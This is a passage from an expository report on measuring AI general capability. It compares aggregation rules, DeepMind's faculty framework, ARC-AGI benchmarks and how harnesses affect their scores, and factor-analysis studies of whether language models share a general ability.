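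### Averages and bottlenecks

Suppose a system is perfect in nine domains and has no long-term memory at all. Its average score is 90%. If the overall score is the lowest of the ten instead, it is 0%. The geometric mean, which one finds by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, is also 0%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Here is what happens under each rule as the system's memory improves:

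| Memory score | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging the scores lets strength in one domain fully make up for weakness in another, while taking the minimum doesn't let it make up for any. Hendrycks and colleagues use the average but acknowledge its main defect, which is that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% despite having a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total. They also compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. If that comparison is right, the minimum or the geometric mean would be a better choice than their own total.

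However, those two rules would have shown no progress between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both had a zero for memory, so both would have scored 0% overall, despite the large improvement in mathematics and reasoning. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive near zero. If a grader had given GPT-5 one of the ten memory points, its average would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 49%.

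The average is the best of the three feedback signals for a research team, because an improvement in any ability raises it. But it gives the team no reason to work on memory before easier problems. A high average also does not show that a system has every ability on the list, and the minimum is the score to check for that.

Equal weights also don't give every ability equal influence. A system that cannot process images loses at least 14 points, 10 for visual processing and 4 for the visual tasks in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable.

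### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed a different list for Google DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The list draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking, whereas CHC theory comes mainly from correlations between test scores. The framework uses human performance as its reference point throughout, unlike the earlier measure that Shane Legg, a co-author, developed with Hutter.

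Eight of the ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, for example by noticing that an answer is probably wrong. Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and changing strategy. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

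Starting from human psychology evidently doesn't determine which abilities to test, since the two lists differ in ways that would change a total score. Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or want, two points out of 100 and spread other social skills over several domains. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition one of their ten faculties but don't include a separate one for mathematics. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want evaluators to measure it separately. GPT-5 lost seven points for speed under the Hendrycks scheme.

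Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol. In the first stage, evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, and evaluators should keep them private so that developers cannot train on them. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including those by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues, lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

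Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a cognitive profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. The paper illustrates these profiles with three hypothetical systems and does not rate any real ones.

Reporting no total score avoids having to weight the faculties, but it doesn't settle whether one weak faculty limits the whole system. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations, while a system above the median on all ten should do well in many situations. This is a minimum rule, because the system's lowest percentile decides which description applies.

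This standard is also stricter than it may appear, since few people are above average at everything. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so more people would pass. If scores follow a bell curve and every two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would pass, and the other ten would count as having a significant weakness. With only five abilities, one person in six would pass. The length of the list therefore affects how strict the standard is, even though nobody has set any weights.

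### Whose memory is it?

The two groups also disagree about what they are testing. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people will use them together. They judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information over time, regardless of the mechanism. A system whose harness saves notes every evening and feeds them back to the model the next morning could do well on DeepMind's memory tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues would regard the notes as a contortion that hides the model's inability to learn.

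A test that includes the tools can measure the wrong ability. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, for example, the test measures searching rather than memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and say that evaluators should at least give the human participants the same tools, but they leave the details to the designers of each test.

The harness can greatly affect a model's results. Kang, who manages benchmarks at Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, describes a dispute over a benchmark that Kaggle had published with one AI laboratory. A competing laboratory reran it and reported much better results for its own model. According to Kang, that laboratory had turned on compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a long exchange so that the model can continue, and Kaggle had not used it for any model. A user choosing a product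 should probably compare the complete systems, but a researcher testing whether a new model learns better than the last one has to keep the harness the same.

### What the hackathon produced

Burnell and colleagues found that good tests were particularly scarce for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) therefore announced a public Kaggle competition to design tests for these four faculties and for executive functions. It ran from March 17 to April 16, 2026, with $200,000 in prizes.

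*Turn Bench*, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple games that one of its designers describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources every turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes halfway through, so the player may need to abandon the original plan. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake, but wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

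In the battle games, the player has a team of three creatures and must discover which is effective against which opponent. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but then tried its other creatures again. By the time it settled on a choice, around turn 13, the rules had reversed, and the model didn't look for a new match. The designer attributes this to both weak working memory and inflexibility. A cognitive profile requires assigning each score to a single ability, which is therefore hard to do with a low score on these games.

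All five of the designer's human testers found the battle games quite trivial. This suggests that the games are fair, but five people are not a representative sample and their results cannot provide percentiles. The designer also doubts that success at the games would carry over to real work, and notes that a score may depend on the prompt's wording as well as the model's ability.

Other entrants tested the same faculties quite differently. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a test of executive functions in which a model schedules work shifts, and a computer can calculate the best possible schedule for comparison. The shared label doesn't show whether shift scheduling and farm games measure the same ability. To find out, researchers would have to give both tests to many systems and see whether the scores correlate.

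For metacognition, *Turn Bench* considered using bets instead of asking models how confident they were. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses four, and declining to answer scores zero, a model trying to maximise its points should answer only when it thinks it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Its choices therefore reveal its confidence. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), another metacognition entry, ranked seven models on 100 items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 and Google's Gemma-3-27B last with 0.30. A cognitive profile would also need results from people on the same items.

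nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that the results came out on June 1 and that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also repeats complaints from an online forum that AI had written another winning entry, but it neither names the entry nor offers evidence that the complaints were justified. While the competition was still running, Kang and Aaron had said that judging creativity required human experts, and that getting the experts to agree was work in itself.

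### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC theory is based on differences among people. An ability that everyone has to about the same degree produces no differences in test scores, so factor analysis cannot detect it. For example, almost every adult can remember something of the previous day, so psychologists mostly measure how much people remember. For GPT-5, the question was whether it could remember the previous day at all. A list derived from human differences could leave out other abilities that people share and machines lack.

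It may also group abilities in ways that don't suit machines. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, none with sounds, and one point out of four with images. On speed, it earned the points for reading, writing and arithmetic and none of the other seven, several of which involved images or sound. Khoja and Hiscott report a similar pattern in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used set of figure-completion puzzles. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the picture.

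These results suggest that the type of input may have affected GPT-5's performance more than whether a task tested reasoning, memory or speed. But they come from very few models, and finding out which abilities correlate in machines would require a factor analysis of many systems.

The first problem affects DeepMind's list less, because the list doesn't depend only on differences between people's scores. Burnell and colleagues note, for example, that learning skills can be separated from learning facts in humans. But this is evidence about human brains, and a machine with a different structure might learn both in the same way, or fail at one for reasons that have no human equivalent.

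Hendrycks and colleagues answer that CHC theory has more empirical support than any other model of human intelligence, and they refer readers to its critics. That support concerns people, so it doesn't show that the categories fit machines. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human abilities probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser. They call their list a starting point and say that it describes what a system can do, not how it does it.

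This reply works if the list is used only as a checklist. A system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation falls short of a person, however its abilities are organised internally. But both groups also want to use the scores to diagnose what needs fixing, which requires categories that match the causes of failure. If a model fails at matrix puzzles because it misreads the pictures, a team that relies on its low reasoning score will try to fix its reasoning instead of its perception. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still need to learn how weaknesses in each faculty affect performance on real tasks.

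Chollet objects to including crystallized abilities, which depend on what someone has already learned, and would use the rest of the human list only as inspiration. If one counts general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as crystallized, removing them leaves seven domains and 70 points. GPT-4 then scores 9 out of 70, or 13%, and GPT-5 scores 28 out of 70, or 40%. Both percentages are lower than with the full list, but progress looks faster because GPT-5's score is about three times GPT-4's instead of about twice.

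Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason to include knowledge, since they define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, who knows a great deal. Testing knowledge would distract from Chollet's purpose, which is to measure how efficiently a system learns.

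## Testing how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks

Chollet has tried three times to build a test from tasks that are new to both the systems and their developers. His 2019 Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1, and successors followed in March 2025 and March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, publishes the tests, runs leading models on them and holds yearly contests.

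### Coloured grids

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grids contain blue outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grids, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and the broken ones are unchanged. The test-taker must do the same to a new grid with outlines of other shapes and sizes. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report that introduced the third test, people spend about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

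Solving this example takes no words or schooling, but it does require seeing an outline as one object whose inside differs from its outside. The designers try to use only such core knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and goal-directed creatures that people have at birth or acquire very early. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a question in English would favour anyone who already knew English. A high score would then partly reflect earlier learning.

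ARC-AGI-2 also uses grids, but its rules have more steps, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle. Official scores on both tests come from puzzles that the foundation keeps secret, but developers can still train a model for the format. They can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After a model has trained on millions of these, a secret puzzle may differ little from one it has practised.

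The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or design. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as plain numbers, without naming the test or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those numbers. Its training data must have included ARC puzzles or discussions of them. But the model could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles alone, so this is weak evidence of large-scale practice, and it doesn't show how many points the practice added to its score.

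### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In such a game, a player might press a key, see a small square move left, steer it into a striped block and notice that the block disappears. The player must then guess whether removing blocks is the goal or just a step towards it. Each later level combines what the player learned in earlier ones.

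The foundation set up its own game studio and tried to make every game different from existing games and from the others in the test. The designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

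There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The foundation uses the semi-private games to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games are sent to outside companies. It reserves the fully private games for its contest, where systems run without internet access.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and the designers considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation therefore states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that somebody can solve each game, but a typical person would probably get stuck in some.

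### Scoring a game

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time. For each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

The human figure comes only from people who completed the level. The foundation ranks them by the number of actions they used and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. If that person needed 10 actions and the system needed 20, the level score is (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. Later levels count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels:

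| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | failed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 3.03 |

The system scores 3.03 ÷ 15, or 20%, on this game, and its overall score is the average across all games. Two caps keep a lucky shortcut from distorting the result. The first limits the ratio of human to system actions to 1.15. The published formula squares this ratio after capping it, so one level can earn 132%, although the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum. The second cap limits the game score to the completed levels' share of the total weight, which is 6 ÷ 15 = 40% here. On the official leaderboard, the foundation also stops a system once it has used five times as many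 actions on a level as people do.

Squaring makes the score very sensitive to wasted moves. A system that solved every level but took three times as many actions as people would score only 11%. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total (*Schema*, 2026), or about seven per game. In a seven-level game, a system that matched people on the first two levels and then got stuck would also score 11%, since 3 ÷ 28 = 0.107. A research team would need the level scores or recordings of play to tell whether a system with this score has to learn to waste fewer moves or to finish the games.

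Only moves in the game count as actions under this rule, so time spent thinking does not lower the score. The score therefore measures one part of Chollet's formula, the experience a system needs on a new task. It is not reduced to account for what the system learned beforehand.

### The harness problem

At launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models on the semi-private games, with 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Its researchers published their explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

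They blamed two features of the foundation's harness, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), describes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and compacted the older material instead of deleting it. With these changes, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the 13.3% came from the public games, which is why it is higher than 7.8%.

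In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long exchanges. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with the adapter, at $18,817. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In these games, keeping earlier reasoning apparently helped Astra more than doing extra reasoning at each turn.

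In December the foundation released new results, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The official record on ARC-AGI-3 now looks like this:

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
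| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. As Constantin notes, part of that improvement came from the harness rather than the new model. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, where the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in about two months.

The foundation originally wanted no special harness on its official leaderboard because a general intelligence would not need help with each new task. It had some evidence for this from researchers who built harnesses using only three public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such a harness may contain strategies that its builders worked out for particular games, in which case the score partly measures the builders'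 skill.

That objection applies much less to OpenAI's adapter, which keeps the model's thoughts and doesn't need to contain any advice about the games. The people who set the human baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo held that a fair interface should neither add nor hide information, and the standard harness hides some. I think the adapter score is the better comparison with people.

 

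The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it is the same for every model, while each company designs its own adapter. It also still separates the leading models. In December, the standard scores ranged from 49.8% to 81.2%, while the two adapter scores were 97.5% and 100%. But models that solve nearly everything when they keep their reasoning may differ on the standard harness mainly in how well they write notes to themselves, which is useful but narrower than the ability to learn an unfamiliar game.

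Perception may also affect the scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had ruled this out because Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on a game once it had the right strategy. But the Duke harness also let the model run programs on its record of past screens, which could have helped it perceive as well as plan.

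### Efficient learning, practice or a narrow test

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 results give some support to the idea that models now learn new tasks efficiently. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and the baseline is demanding because it excludes everyone who failed the level. The foundation also observed that Astra wrote down each game's rules as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening.

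However, Astra was efficient only in its use of actions. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers at most $21 per game ($115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved). Nobody knows how much of what Astra learned in training helped it in the games, and any such knowledge would lower its score under Chollet's formula.

Practice could also explain part of the rise. Developers had 25 public games to study from March onward, and OpenAI examined the test closely enough to publish an analysis of it. This does not establish that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of the games. Scores on the public games are poor evidence of how well a system learns, since the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues reported about 99% on the public games with a harness that makes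 a model write each game's rules as a program, but they reran the low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result.

The foundation looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. This requires knowing which set is harder, but its documents conflict. The March report describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's current testing policy states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This gap fits the March description, but it could also mean that Sol had already learned something from the public games.

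Changing the test's format is a better check of whether a system can learn new tasks. By December 2025 the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) attributed this result to optimisation for the test. Three months later, the leading models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3. If success on the earlier puzzles had reflected a general ability to learn new tasks, more of it should have carried over. Sol's score nearly tripled once it kept its reasoning, so the harness accounts for some of the drop, but probably not all of it.

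The test was also narrow, whichever explanation is right. The foundation describes its games as deterministic and closed-ended, with a tightly limited format, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A player can finish most of the games in a few minutes, and none requires language or dealing with other people. The results therefore support the fairly specific conclusion that leading models that keep their reasoning can work out the rules of a small, predictable world in about as few moves as people. The contribution of practice with the format is still unknown.

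Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A high score in the first week, before anyone could practise, would be good evidence of general learning. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the new test will also demand a different ability. ARC Prize wrote in 2025 that AGI would arrive when nobody could find tasks that were easy for humans and hard for AI. The new test may not fit that principle, because inventing new ideas is not easy for most humans.

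### What the series led researchers to build

Chollet wanted a feedback signal that would lead researchers toward systems that learn efficiently, but for the first few years it mostly led them to build programs that search for solutions. The winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the secret ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and most successful entrants used the same approach until 2023. Much of the intelligence in such a program comes from the person who chose the operations.

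The 2024 contest did better, with a breakthrough called test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights using the few examples in the puzzle before it answers. This is close to what Chollet was asking for, because the system learns something from each new puzzle. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, and ARC Prize (2024) reports that at least seven start-ups changed their priorities to work on the test.

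The larger advance of that year was the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize (2025) credits the benchmark with pinpointing the arrival of these models, and ordinary language models had done badly on it for years. This does not show that the benchmark led to the advance, and the foundation itself traces reasoning models to work on chains of thought in 2022.

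In 2025 the contest's ranking differed from the one Chollet's definition would suggest. A team from NVIDIA won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training and large numbers of artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost at $0.20 per task. The first prize for papers went to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only about 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and scored about 8%. Third place went to CompressARC, which, as ARC Prize explains, learns from a single puzzle with no earlier training and scored about 4%. Researchers may learn more about efficient learning from these small systems than from the winner, but the leaderboard ranks them below it, so the foundation needed the separate prize for papers to reward them.

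Researchers who limit their own training data can still use the older tests. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half and argues that ARC-AGI-1 is not yet saturated as a measure of data efficiency. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

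ARC Prize (2026) gave its June milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python programs. The team found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the board as an image. Tufa Labs also won the final contest in December, with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 prize for a perfect score remains unclaimed. ARC-AGI-3 also drew attention to memory. The first prize for papers went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who give a model a complete record of what it saw and did and let it search that record with code.

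The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had to run his system offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents test guesses with short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices, including ways of compressing a large model to fit on the contest's hardware. Keeping a file of rejected guesses could help an agent with many kinds of work, while fitting the model on that hardware is mostly useful for winning the contest.

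The official ARC-AGI-3 score has been hard to use as an everyday guide. The foundation's policy is that companies should not use its evaluations as a development tool, and one of the June prizewinners found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. The score also had little room to show small improvements. The four models tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, and OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 reached only 0.4%. By September, Astra, run with the provider adapter, scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort and 99.9% with a lot of reasoning effort.

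## Using factor analysis to look for a general ability

Every benchmark covers only some kinds of task, and ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow one. A laboratory that wants a single score for general capability therefore has to find out whether systems that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. If they do, one number can summarise the results with little loss; otherwise it mostly reflects the choice of tests. Psychologists use factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's table of correlations, to study this in people. Since 2023 several groups have applied it to language models.

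### From scores to eigenvalues

The procedure starts by standardising each test, which means subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would dominate the result. Suppose that five of ten models score 50% on a programming test and the other five score 70%. The average is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, so the standardised scores are −1 and +1. After the same step for a science test and a writing test, the ten models look like this:

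| Number of models | Programming | Science | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The correlation between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores. Eight of the ten models are on the same side of the average in both programming and science, so each has a product of +1. The other two are on opposite sides, so each has a product of −1. The correlation is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. The other two pairs of tests also correlate at 0.6.

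The next step is to weight the test scores so that their sum varies as much as possible across the models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variation. Here the best weight is 1 ÷ √3 for every test. The sum is then 1.73 for the three models that do well on everything, 0.58 for the three with one weak test, and −1.73 for the other four. The variance of these sums is 2.2. Statisticians call the weighted sum the first principal component and its variance an eigenvalue.

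Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3 and the first component accounts for 2.2 ÷ 3, or 73%, of it. The remaining variance comes from differences in performance between tests, such as doing better at programming than at science. It is split equally between two independent components, each with an eigenvalue of 0.4.

Researchers interpret a component by its loadings, which are its correlations with the individual tests. Here all three loadings are 0.86, so the component reflects general performance on the tests. If only the programming and science tests had high loadings, they might call it technical skill instead.

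### Components and factors

A principal component summarises all the variation in the scores, including variation specific to one test, such as the effect of an unusual answer format. A factor model instead treats each score as the sum of a common factor, multiplied by the test's loading, and a part specific to that test. The common factor then has to explain only the correlations between tests. If one factor is enough, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so three loadings of 0.77 reproduce the correlations of 0.6. The factor accounts for 0.77², or about 60%, of the variance on each test, and the other 40% is specific to the test.

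For the same ten models, the first component therefore accounts for 73% of the variance and the factor for 60%. Some researchers also report the factor's share of the common variance, which excludes variance specific to individual tests. That share is 100% here, as it is in any factor model with only one factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, prefers factor models to principal component analysis, which implicitly assumes that benchmarks have no measurement error. That assumption is doubtful because language models lose points over the wording of a question or the required format.

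### Deciding how many factors to keep

Unrelated tests also correlate a little by chance, particularly when there are few models. Parallel analysis is the standard way to allow for this. The researcher shuffles each column of scores separately, which destroys any connection between the tests, and calculates the eigenvalues again. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled data.

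Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this test to 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The largest eigenvalue was 4.50, above the threshold of 2.06 from shuffled data. The second largest was 0.35, below its threshold of 1.48, so the test supports one factor.

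An older method, Kaiser's rule, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which can be too many in small samples. When Krakauer analysed six benchmarks and only nine models, the second factor had an eigenvalue of 1.49. Kaiser's rule would have kept it, but shuffled data of that size can produce a second eigenvalue as high as 1.92.

### One factor or several

In the earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. A method that balances accuracy against simplicity suggested three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. The factor model fitted the data poorly, as they had expected with so few systems, but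 a second analysis better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way.

Most later studies kept one factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests from a public leaderboard for open models. They had expected a general ability above four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list, but fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but that did not fit well either. They settled on a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

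They named the general factor "artificial general ability". They avoided the word "intelligence" partly because their tests included no spatial tasks. Gignac had also argued earlier that language models may show achievement, meaning learned expertise, rather than intelligence. The paper leaves that question open, so Krakauer wrongly reports that it calls the factor "artificial general achievement".

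Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor accounting for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, and also retained one factor. Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, so neither result independently confirms the other.

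| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors kept | Largest share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 3 | 33% (factor) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% (factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 1 | 75% (factor) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1 | 79.4% (component) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | 1 | 90% (component) |

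The shares in the last column are not comparable, so the average correlations are a better guide. If K tests have an average correlation of r, the first principal component must account for at least r + (1 − r) ÷ K of the variance. By this formula, the first component would account for at least 75% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's data, which is not far below Zhu's figure.

A single general factor would account for at least 58% of the variance in the 2023 data, even though the largest factor in that study accounts for only 33%. The difference comes mainly from rotation, which re-expresses the same variance along new axes, each close to one cluster of tests. Rotation spreads the general variance over all the factors, which then correlate with one another, in this case at 0.22 to 0.51. The 2023 study and the later ones therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All of them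 found that most tests correlate positively, and usually more strongly than the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give for people.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that kept eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a target for the total variance explained. Zhu also compared different numbers of factors by how well they predicted each benchmark's scores from the other 11. Although parallel analysis had kept only one factor, three predicted the four work benchmarks slightly better, reducing the average squared error by about 4% of a benchmark's variance. The advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. A single score therefore seems to lose a little information about these models.

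### What the factor is a factor of

Factor analysis can also examine the questions within one benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject areas. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, analyses 29 models' answers to 428 of these questions. They report an omega of 0.998, which they interpret as one factor accounting for 99.8% of the common variance. But their formula for omega assumes a single factor, and omega approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. With 428 questions, omega would be 0.98 even if every question had a loading of just 0.3.

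Comparing subjects is more informative. Sharma and colleagues found that, after allowing for the general factor, models' results on two questions were no more closely correlated when the questions came from the same subject than when they came from different subjects. This is a good reason to distrust separate rankings of models in chemistry and history based on these questions. The questions could still measure several abilities that don't correspond to subjects, such as recalling facts and calculating.

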